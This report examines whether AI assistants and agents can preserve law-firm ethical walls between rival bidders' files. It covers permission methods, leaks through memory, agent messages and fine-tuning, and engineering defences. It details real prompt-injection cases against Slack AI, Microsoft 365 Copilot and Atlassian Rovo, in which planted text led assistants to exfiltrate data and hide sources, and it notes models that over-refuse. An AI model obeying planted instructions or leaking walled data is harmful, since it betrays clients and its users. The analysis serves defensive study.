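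These results come from one medical dataset with a fixed set of roles and levels. PERMIT learns separate settings for each permission state, which may be hard to maintain at a law firm that opens new matters every week. Like Chain-of-Authorization, it also has to be given the user's permission. Sun and colleagues claim no formal security guarantee and recommend using PERMIT to strengthen existing access controls rather than replace them.

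### A second model at the gate

A guard model only has to label material, so it might catch confidential information that an agent writing a marketing report would let through. Cyberhaven's agents often recognised confidential material and published it anyway, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models agree closely with people when asked to label information as sensitive.

There is little direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, to read each question and predict which permission it needed. With three possible labels, it worked well, and accuracy for users with the right permission fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points. With 57 labels, accuracy fell by 13 to 14 points, probably because the classifier assigned questions to the wrong category. They list no usable result for the datasets with 100 and 1,234 document labels, and a large law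 firm has more matters than that. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and a modern classifier should do better, but it would face the same difficulty with the two bidders, because "What is the client's limit?" belongs to Matter A or Matter B depending on who asks.

Checking the answer instead avoids that problem, but the guard then needs either a list of restricted facts or the walled documents themselves to identify what is secret. CI-Work's automated judge had such a list and a task similar to a guard's, deciding whether a finished message disclosed a given item. It still disagreed with people in 9% to 17% of cases.

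An output guard also checks only the agent's final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent can disclose information earlier, in its search queries, the data it sends to other tools and the notes it saves. If the agent puts Bidder B's limit into a web search, a guard that checks the final email won't detect the disclosure.

### Refusing people who are entitled to know

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least in CI-Work, but it also left out nearly half of the information its messages needed to include. A firm that chose its assistant by leak rate alone would pick that model, and its lawyers would soon stop using it or start pasting documents into another tool.

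Every method here makes the model somewhat less useful. Chain-of-Authorization lowered accuracy for entitled users by between 3 and 10 points on a general-knowledge exam, compared with the same models trained without permissions. An earlier steering method that Sun and colleagues tested cut Llama's leakage to 1%, but also lowered its F1 score to 0.62, compared with 0.83 with a plain instruction. Baek and colleagues also count excessive caution as a failure, which is sensible because a system that never answers would get a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks.

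A refusal can also reveal that a document exists, just as a notice about a skipped document can. Chain-of-Authorization teaches the model to say that it can't tell the user something. Suppose Ben gets that reply when he asks whether the other bidder has raised its limit, but gets "I found nothing" when he asks about an invented bidder. He has learned that the firm holds a document on the subject. If search never retrieves the document, the system can answer "I found nothing" to both questions.

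### How often is often enough?

Li and colleagues consider external filters too rigid for systems whose users and permissions keep changing. Sun and colleagues give a better argument for involving the model: access control determines what a model receives but does little to control what it does next. They are right, because a folder's label can't show which sentences of a staffing email would help Ana guess Bidder B's price, and someone or something has to read the email to find out.

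But the experiments with the best results didn't test that kind of judgement. In Chain-of-Authorization and PERMIT, the model received the correct permission as an input and had to follow it. In CI-Work, where models had to work out from the situation who should receive what information, they disclosed something sensitive in 16% to 51% of tasks. The argument for relying on the model is that it can judge context, but the evidence that models can withhold information comes mostly from tests in which that judgement had already been made for them.

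Small leak rates also add up over many answers. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At PERMIT's 2.5%, a hundred answers that involve restricted text have a 92% chance of producing at least one leak. At 0.14%, a typical figure for Chain-of-Authorization against users with the wrong label, the chance is 13% after a hundred answers and 75% after a thousand. Real errors aren't independent and probably cluster around certain questions, but if one of those questions is about price, a single leak is enough to reveal a bidder's limit.

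People leak too, and nobody has measured how often, so it's fair to ask why a model should have to be perfect. That depends on which person the model stands in for. Ben isn't trusted to keep quiet about Matter A, because he never sees it. Laddie likewise kept the three people from Robson Rhodes away from the other side rather than rely on their discretion alone. In the auction, only the partner's discretion matters in this way, and both bidders agreed to that. It isn't clear that they agreed to rely on the discretion of a language model that reads the same two files.

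For now, a model's judgement is better suited to work within one matter, where it can keep a client's health problems out of a fee estimate and a mistake does not carry information across the barrier. When the context holds both bidders' papers, the partner should read the email before it is sent, and the software should block the agent from sending it without that review. Such a review is practical for a four-line email but much less so for a forty-page memo, where the only trace of Bidder B's limit might be an oddly confident recommendation.

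## Can walled information cross through memory, shared agents or training?

A partner who reads each email before it goes out can stop Bidder B's limit from reaching Ana by email. But an agent also writes text that doesn't go out by email, such as notes for later tasks, summaries and messages to other agents. If the agent included the limit in any of these, the figure could turn up in Ana's work even though nobody on her team opened Ben's file.

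### Notes that outlast the task

An agent with persistent memory saves short notes as it works and retrieves them for later tasks, much as RAG retrieves passages. But the agent writes these notes itself, and they have no access list unless the designers add one.

AI systems can use stored notes in answers where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether 18 models let memories from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. The models did worst when memories of the user's education were paired with questions about health, failing 61% of the time. When a question repeated a phrase from a stored memory, they failed 52.5% of the time. Another common mistake, with a failure rate of 45.1%, was applying the user's details to someone else in a similar position. These were personal memories, so the rates don't carry over to a law firm, but the last mistake is relevant to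 Bidders A and B because their positions are so similar.

Many other tests can't detect this kind of leak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that current benchmarks clear an agent's memory between tasks, so nothing can pass from one session to the next.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes giving each note an audience, namely the people present in the conversation it came from. Before the agent answers, the software checks who is present now. If *V* is that group and Aud(*m*) is the audience of note *m*, the note may enter the context only if

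*V* ⊆ Aud(*m*)

Suppose the partner and Ben discuss the limit with the agent, and the partner later brings Ana into a different conversation with it. The software leaves the note from the first conversation out of the second because Ana wasn't in the first. If the software can't identify who is present, it includes only public notes.

No forbidden note got through in 79 invented scenarios, though Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. The rule also doesn't help when the partner works alone, because both bidders' notes then pass the test. A law firm would therefore have to tag notes with the matter as well as the people. Liu doesn't cover the agent's later actions, which would include emailing Ana.

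### Summaries and caches

Suppose the partner asks the agent for a digest of the week's work, and the agent saves it in a general folder. The digest inherits that folder's access list. If it mentions that the second bidder can raise its bid, anyone who can open the folder can read that, even though the files for both matters are still closed to outsiders.

Designers can make labels follow information into summaries, but only if the system records where each fact came from. One of the memory stores in Liu's system keeps a running summary for each person or company, which mixes facts from several conversations without recording their origin. The software can't check such a summary fact by fact, so it withholds all of it from everyone but the agent's owner. In the auction, it could withhold the summary of the target company, which both teams would want.

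An assistant may cache its answers, storing them to reuse when somebody asks a similar question. If Ben asks what the client will pay and Ana later asks nearly the same thing, she could get his answer even if she isn't allowed to see the documents behind it. The assistant wouldn't search for documents, so the permission filter would never run. Ben could also get the cached answer again after losing his own access to those documents.

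A safer cache would record which documents each answer came from and check the asker against those documents' current access lists. Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can recover text from the vectors in a search index, so a firm that deletes a document should delete its vectors too.

### When one agent briefs another

The partner's planning agent might pass calendar work to a scheduling agent that serves every team. The planning agent has to explain the task in a message, which may include far more information than the scheduling agent needs.

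In a medical example from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record. *AgentLeak* tested five models on 1,000 invented scenarios, a quarter of them about legal work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Sensitive data leaked through the agents' messages to each other in 68.8% of runs, through their shared memory in 46.7% and through their final outputs in 27.2%. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

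These rates look worse than they are because El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unneeded field as a leak, even if both agents work for the same person. Half the scenarios also involved an attacker, and the models date from 2024. For an ethical wall, an unneeded field matters most when the second agent also works for the other side.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied who received information when there was no attacker. They ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of two to ten agents. Disclosure to added agents, which was impossible with only the original two, reached 52.2% in larger arrangements, while the overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. So extra agents mainly changed who received the secrets. Changing only the software that ran the agents changed the leakage rate by a factor of about 150.

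One proposed remedy checks information as it passes between agents and disguises or removes protected values that the recipient may not have. This reduced prohibited disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25% and kept 94.1% of permitted ones, compared with 20.5% when the software redacted everything sensitive. Of the prohibited disclosures that remained, 95.5% happened because the software failed to detect the protected value.

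Testing each agent separately isn't enough either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a chain of agents can leak substantial information even when every agent stays within its own privacy limit.

### Harmless facts that add up

Access lists for individual documents cannot solve two old problems in database security. The first is inference, where someone works out a restricted fact from facts they are allowed to see. The second is aggregation, where a collection of facts is more sensitive than any one of them.

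If there are only two bidders and the firm circulates the total hours it has spent on the auction, Ben can subtract his own team's hours to get Ana's team's hours. If hers suddenly jump, he might infer that Bidder A is preparing a new offer.

Other clues take more work to combine. For example, a shared calendar might show Ana's team meeting a lender on Wednesday, the template library might show that somebody has opened the form for increasing a loan, and a room booking might place Bidder A's directors in the building on Thursday. Ben has access to all three but is unlikely to look for them. An agent that searches everything he can open might combine them while answering an innocent question about the timetable.

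*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such connections. They wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact is spread over several sessions and no single session reveals it. In the introductory example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code, and later reads a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The agent then receives an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list.

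The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full conversations instead of stored notes.

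Shared names and reference numbers caused much of the disclosure. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated labels, disclosure through one memory system, MemGPT, fell from 15.0% to 1.9% among cases in which the service, place and date remained visible. A prompt that warned against combining records was less dependable. It roughly halved disclosure with MemGPT but barely changed it with another system, A-Mem. A second model, which was given what each task permitted and checked the finished answers, removed nearly all the disclosures.

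The experiment shows that models sometimes combine scattered facts without being asked. It doesn't measure leaks across an ethical wall, because all the sessions in each case belonged to one user. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite related work by Patil and colleagues, in which an adversary pieced together a secret from several agents' harmless answers. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of these reconstructions.

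An answer can also reveal something it never mentions. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) put 15 randomly chosen facts about a user into a model's context and tested whether an observer could tell from a routine answer if a particular fact was there. In one example, the observer did better than chance even though the answer never discussed the fact. This experiment is close to the noninterference test, and the partner's forty-page memo carries the same risk.

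### Training on the firm's files

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on an organisation's own documents. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model better predicts each next word in those documents. A law firm might do this to teach a model its drafting style. The American Bar Association has warned lawyers about AI tools that learn from what lawyers enter, and a firm that fine-tunes a model on client files is deliberately making it learn from them.

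A model has memorised specific content if it can later reproduce it. Memorisation is more likely when the content appears often in the training documents, as a bid limit might if it is repeated in emails, board papers and several drafts of the same letter. *DOMBA*, which describes a way to train models on restricted documents, argues that the usual methods of limiting exposure fail on such data because the sensitive information recurs in so many examples.

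A document's access list doesn't carry over to the model's weights. Each passage slightly changes many weights that other passages also change, so no separate group of weights corresponds to the letter of advice. If Ben asks the fine-tuned model for the other bidder's limit, it may produce the figure from its weights without retrieving a document, so a search filter can't stop it. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, warn that an organisation's access controls "can completely break down" in this situation.

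### Separate adapters for separate matters

A firm could train one model for each level of access, but *DOMBA* notes that each might then have too little data to be useful. Jayaraman and colleagues keep a shared model and separate only what it learns from restricted files:

1. The organisation sorts its documents into security domains. Everyone who may open one document in a domain may open them all, so a law firm could treat each matter as a domain.
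2. It freezes the shared model and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each domain.
3. When Ana signs in, the surrounding system looks up her domains and attaches them to her question.
4. The model answers with its shared weights and the adapters for those domains.

If *S*u is the set of domains that user *u* may access and *W*s holds the adapter weights for domain *s*, the model may use only

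*W*(*S*u) = ⋃ *W*s, for every *s* in *S*u

The protection comes from this arrangement, because Matter A's documents never affect Matter B's adapter.

The researchers tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on five public datasets that they divided into three to ten domains. They activated one adapter at a time and checked whether an auditor could distinguish that adapter's training documents from those of another domain. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. Scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 on four of the datasets. On the fifth, where the domains were clusters of similar medical questions, they ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. A prompt telling the model to enforce the permissions did not work.

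People with access to several domains are harder to serve. Activating several adapters at once made the answers much worse, and merging them also reduced quality. Training a new adapter on each combination of domains worked best. In one test of this method, users with the right pair of domains scored 59 percentage points higher on factual questions than users with the wrong pair. The gap was only 20 points when two separate adapters ran together and 18 when the researchers merged them. But *n* domains have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or more than a million for 20 matters. A firm would need far fewer adapters, since it would train them only for the combinations its staff can access.

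In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate way of merging adapters and found no consistent benefit. Their merged adapters scored only about 0.5% on factual questions with one model and 1.2% with the other, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems good enough to use. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high auditor's score as evidence of separation, while Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat a score above chance as a sign of weak privacy. Both readings make sense, because a recognisable adapter helps an auditor confirm that the right one is active but also reveals more if the wrong person gains access to it.

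Adapters can also learn from misfiled documents. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), which unlocks adapters with keys, acknowledges that its method controls which adapter answers but not what it has learned. If somebody misfiled Ben's price memo before training, Matter A's adapter may have learned the price, and moving the memo back won't change that. The partner would get both adapters unless the firm limited each session to one matter. *AC-LoRA* chooses among a user's permitted adapters by how closely they match the question, which would be a poor way to separate two files about the same auction.

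A firm that mainly wants a consistent drafting style can avoid most of this by training the model on templates and using permission-aware search to retrieve the facts of each case. The firm can change search permissions the same day, but a trained model keeps what it has learned.

### Getting information back out

If a firm trains a separate adapter for each matter, it can remove what the system learned from Matter A by deleting that matter's adapter and every combined adapter that used its documents, because the shared model never learned from them. If the firm trained one model on everything, it has no separate part to delete. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse.

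The surest remedy is to take a version of the model from before it was trained on the file and retrain it without the file, which can be expensive. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to try to remove the information. The results are hard to verify, because a model that no longer outputs Bidder A's limit may still hold it in its weights.

Saved notes are easier to delete, but copies may remain. Lahjouji and Colaco's survey found no control that fully meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory. The firm would have to trace the digest, the cached answer and any note that a second agent made from the first one's message. *MemLeak* (2026) tests whether an agent can recover a deleted fact from an image it has kept. In the auction, that image might be a scanned page with the price on it.

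### The lawyer who changes teams

When a lawyer leaves Matter A for another team, the firm can't make her forget the file, a problem KPMG faced. But before moving an AI agent from Matter A to Matter B, the firm can read the agent's notes, delete them or start a new copy with an empty memory. A reviewer should read the notes together, because facts that look harmless separately may reveal the secret when combined.

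Starting with an empty memory can make an agent's answers worse. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that persistent memory increased leakage over time but also improved the agents' answers. Filtering reduced both leakage and answer quality, and a strict filter brought them close to the levels without memory. For each of the eight participants in a small pilot, more personal attributes were first inferred with memory on than with it off, even though participants had been told not to state any.

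Walled information can spread further through an AI system than through a lawyer who changes teams. If Ana moves, she takes her knowledge to one new team and usually knows which client it came from, so the firm has one person to keep away from Matter B. Her agent's notes may go into a store that every other agent in the firm can search, and the firm then has to find every task that has used them since. A fine-tuned model can serve hundreds of people at once.

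## How has prompt injection drawn confidential documents out of AI assistants?

Information behind a barrier can leak accidentally through an agent's notes or a trained model. In an auction, some people also have a reason to steal it, and an AI system that reads their emails and documents gives them a new way to try. A rival bidder could use prompt injection by planting instructions for the model in an email to the firm, and a colleague on the wrong side of the barrier could plant them somewhere that everyone's assistant searches.

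### Borrowed permissions

When a user asks an AI assistant a question, the model receives the developer's rules, the question and any passages the search has found as one long text. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, traces prompt injection to this mixture, because a model can't reliably tell the developer's instructions from the rest. The model usually treats a retrieved email as text to summarise, but it sometimes follows an instruction written in the email.

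Permission checks don't stop this attack, because whoever planted the text never tries to open Matter A's file, which they have no right to read. Ana asks the question, so the search runs with her permissions and returns only documents she may read. Every check works correctly, but the planted text then directs an assistant that has Ana's access. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

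Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a misdirected agent can reach far more data than its current request involves. Unless the firm limits the partner's agent to one matter, it can reach both bidders' files.

An attacker also needs a way to get the information out. The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a route for sending data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) applies the phrase to a case at Microsoft and says he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

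Ana's agent has all three. It reads privileged files, reads what the seller and the seller's advisers send, and can send email. Removing the email tool may not stop documents from leaking, because the software that displays the agent's answers can also contact outside websites. A law firm can't easily stop the agent from reading outsiders' text either, since reading what the other side sends is a large part of the job.

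A successful attack can send documents outside the organisation or to the wrong colleague inside it. Either would hurt Bidder A. An ethical wall exists to prevent the internal leak, but most of the published cases show documents leaving the organisation.

### Slack AI and the private channels

The case closest to an ethical wall concerns Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. Slack divides conversations into public channels, which anyone in the organisation's workspace can read, and private channels, which only their members can read. Slack AI answers a user's questions by searching the private channels the user belongs to and all the public ones, including those the user has never joined.

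In August 2024, PromptArmor demonstrated that someone could obtain information from a private Slack channel without being a member. The test secret was an API key, a password that one program uses to sign in to another. The attacker planted text in a public channel that the victim didn't have to belong to. When the victim asked Slack AI about the key, the answer included a link that would send the key to an outside server if the victim clicked it.

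Slack's membership rules worked throughout. The attacker never opened the private channel, and Slack AI showed the victim only content the victim already had access to. The information barrier failed inside the model's context, which contained both the attacker's public message and the victim's private one.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. According to PromptArmor, Slack judged the evidence insufficient five days later and explained that every member of a workspace can search public channels, which was "intended behavior". The explanation was true, but it didn't address what the public message could make Slack AI do with private ones. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day.

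Slack (2024) described a risk that arose "under very limited and specific circumstances" and required an account in the same workspace. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that the company didn't name PromptArmor or directly confirm that it had patched the same flaw, though its statement referred to a researcher's blog post of 20 August.

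Slack meant the need for an account as reassurance, and it does help protect against outsiders. But an information barrier is meant to stop insiders like Ben, who already has an account. If the firm had kept Matter A's discussions in a private Slack channel, he could have received part of them without appearing in its member list, provided Ana asked about the right subject and clicked on a link.

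The victim would also have had trouble finding the cause. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer, but in this demonstration it cited only the victim's own private channel. In PromptArmor's second demonstration, which produced a link to a fake login page, Slack AI did cite the planted message. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began searching uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could now plant text in a document and wait for an employee to upload it, but had not tested this. Administrators could turn the file search off.

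### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email, an attack known as EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account, and the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions planted in the email, and data left the organisation as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

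According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files or emails Copilot had fetched. The context didn't contain everything the employee could open, but a question about a confidential deal would bring the deal's papers into it.

Several Microsoft safeguards failed in sequence: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that limited which websites the page could contact. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the original report that Willison was commenting on, explains that the classifier's task was the hardest because a planted instruction can read like a normal request to the human recipient, and developers have few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier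 on.

Ravia argues that the basic fault was letting an email from outside the organisation direct how the model used its internal data. The classifier and filters were attempts to catch the consequences.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw privately in January, Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies went public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

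Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". However, the theft was a demonstration, and they accept that there was no evidence of criminal use.

GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists two severity scores for this flaw (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the flaw as letting an attacker reach beyond the faulty component into something separately protected, and the National Vulnerability Database didn't. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

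It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Yet Aim says on its own question-and-answer page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added such options, and concede that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Ana's assistant, for example, might never read the seller's replies.

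### More of the same in 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Copilot, this time in the tool that searches a whole organisation's content. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that an attacker could have taken data including emails, meeting details, private company files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click one link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it.

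The link itself contained the instruction, so the attacker didn't need to plant anything in the company's files or inboxes. Varonis says the attack combined this weakness with two older kinds of web flaw. In its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical, said it had fully fixed it and recorded no exploitation.

On 3 December, Aim's former research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, and like EchoLeak they required no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's three fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no case in which the attacks had been used against real targets.

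All three attacks began with an email containing hidden instructions, but they differed in how the data got out. One safeguard that failed was a block on outgoing traffic that Microsoft had described in its documentation. The sequence suggests that Microsoft has been blocking the routes out one at a time, while Copilot has remained liable to follow instructions in text from strangers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made."

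Cato, Varonis and PromptArmor all sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when the problem looks serious. But Microsoft fixed the flaws they reported and gave two of them high severity ratings, which makes the findings hard to dismiss as marketing. The number of Copilot cases doesn't show that Copilot is weaker than its competitors, because researchers tend to attack the products that most companies use.

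Atlassian's agent, Rovo, which works across the company's project-tracking and document software, had a comparable flaw. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that sent project tickets and internal documents to an outside server without a click. The attack worked even when an organisation's administrators had restricted Rovo's use of web search.

### Who would have received the documents?

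| Case | Who could supply the text | What the user had to do | Boundary that failed | Harm demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A colleague in the same workspace | Ask a question and click a link | Private channel and public channel | Information reaches the wrong colleague |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the user | Ask Copilot a question | Outside email and internal data | Information leaves the organisation |
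| SearchLeak, 2026 | Anyone who could get the user to open a link | Click once | Web link and internal search | Information leaves the organisation |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Anyone who could email the user | Ask Copilot a question | Outside email and internal data | Information leaves the organisation |

The public evidence that prompt injection can breach an internal barrier comes mainly from one demonstration, on a product that Slack has since patched. The email attacks may also be relevant, because Ravia reports that EchoLeak worked whatever address the email came from, presumably including Ben's. But the researchers set out to show what an outsider could do, and they didn't test a barrier between two teams.

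The two harms also differ in motive. A rival bidder's agent would gain a great deal from learning Bidder A's limit, could send emails under a false name and might be in another country. Ben would be attacking his own firm from an account in his own name, and discovery could end his career. Most lawyers in his position wouldn't try, but insiders sometimes take that risk, as the Wells Fargo broker who traded on a customer's secret did, so a barrier has to stop dishonest colleagues too.

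The lack of known thefts is somewhat reassuring. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak before the researchers published the details, so criminals had little time to copy the attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, although it judged that attackers could automate it and that its technical impact was total.

Theft by prompt injection would be easy to miss. The logs would record an authorised employee asking a normal question and the assistant opening documents the employee was allowed to see. In the EchoLeak demonstration, the researchers also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of the sources it cited. Reddy and Gujral add that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. A vendor's statement that it found no evidence of theft is therefore informative only if the vendor kept records that would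 reveal one.

### Can models learn to ignore planted text?

Developers defend the model itself mainly by training it to ignore instructions in documents and by adding classifiers that screen text before the model reads it. EchoLeak and ReLeak, which were made public 18 months apart, both got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection.

In Xu and colleagues' collection of research on retrieval systems, few defences focus on the stage where most attacks begin. They classed 64 papers as mainly about attacks, 56 as mainly about defences and 15 as mainly about evaluation. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by planting material before any search takes place. Only four of the defence papers mainly protect that stage, for instance by checking where a document came from before the system indexes it.

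They found a wider gap for attacks that don't depend on knowing what the user will ask. Such attacks made up 31 of the 64, but only two defence papers and one evaluation paper focused on them. These attacks are more realistic for a law firm, since a rival bidder can't know what Ana will type. Many of the defences also look for text that seems out of place, while the newer attacks use fluent text that matches the surrounding documents. Most of the attack papers aim to change a system's answers rather than steal documents, so the counts show where defences are lacking, not how often theft would succeed.

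Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that they could defeat most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

Developers nevertheless report progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 11% of the time with its safeguards on. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, though in a different test, and said that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

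The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests in which an adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts. The attacker never succeeded when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, about 18% of first attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in about 79% of these computer-use tests, or 57% when safeguards were added.

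If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time. A result of 79% after 200 attempts suggests that some situations resist almost any number of attempts while others fail quickly. A law firm can therefore learn little from an average success rate unless the test resembles its own system. Reading a seller's documents and drafting emails probably falls between the two settings. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

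The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely, despite such progress. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the database behind it. Engineers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Reddy and Gujral draw the same contrast, noting that natural language is too flexible for the strict checks that work on a database's inputs.

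The Centre and the developers may both be right, because the success rate of attacks can fall for years without reaching zero. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has itself written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Centre and the developers are also measuring different things. A developer wants to know whether its new model is safer than the last one, and a fall from 11% to 1% is a real improvement by that measure. But a law firm has to consider an opponent who can send another email if the first attack fails.

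In England, a firm using an AI assistant would face Lord Millett's test from the KPMG case, under which the risk of disclosure must be real and not merely fanciful. The firm would struggle to call the risk fanciful when the company that built its model had published a figure for it.

The Centre advises organisations to assume that some planted text will get through and to design systems that limit its effects. If the remaining risk is too high, it suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. That advice probably applies to an agent that can read both bidders' price limits, emails from strangers and the partner's address book.

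## Can system design hold the barrier when the model cannot?

Engineers can build the barrier into ordinary software around a language model, on the assumption that the model will sometimes misjudge a document or follow instructions in a stranger's email. That software controls where the model's output may go, whatever the model wrote. The main technique is information-flow control, which attaches restrictions to data and applies them to everything computed from it.

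An access list protects a document but not a summary that an agent makes from it. Under information-flow control, the summary would keep the restrictions of every file used to make it.

### Labels that follow the text

In a simple version, every item carries a label that lists the people who may receive it. Anything computed from two items may go only to the people on both lists. If software computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

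readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Documents in Matter A list Ana and the partner as permitted readers, and documents in Matter B list Ben and the partner. Only the partner is on both lists, so a text that mixes A and B may go to the partner but not to Ana or Ben. The auction timetable lists all three, so adding it to a text doesn't change who may read that text.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies such labels to AI agents. Before a tool sends a message, software checks that every recipient is on the message's list and blocks it otherwise. This check does not depend on the wording, whereas a guard model has to recognise Bidder B's limit to stop it. A long memo for Bidder A would carry a partner-only label even if it never mentioned that limit, because the agent had Matter B's file in its context when writing it.

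A second label records whether outsiders could have influenced a text. The seller's emails are labeled untrusted, and so is anything computed from them. Costa and colleagues let an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Ordinary software tracks both labels, so a planted instruction can't remove them even if the model follows it.

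### When everything becomes partner-only

Labels spread too widely. Nobody can reliably tell which documents in a model's context influenced a given sentence, so the software assumes all of them did. Once the partner's agent has read one document from each matter, only the partner may read anything it writes afterwards, including an email to Ana about who is free on Tuesday.

Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious approach, in which software identifies which messages influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those alone. The agent might then write the staffing email from the calendars, and the email could go to Ana. But the software might overlook a document that mattered.

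The usual solution is declassification, a rule-governed decision to release information that its label would otherwise restrict. It corresponds to an approved wall-crossing. When the software blocks the staffing email, the partner reads it, confirms that it reveals nothing confidential and approves it for Ana. The approval covers only that email and that recipient, so Ana still has no access to the rest of Matter B.

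In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) considered letting their agent ask for a broader release, which would lower the label on the data itself. They decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and a person can judge that better for a single action. For a similar reason, compliance departments approve a named person for a named deal.

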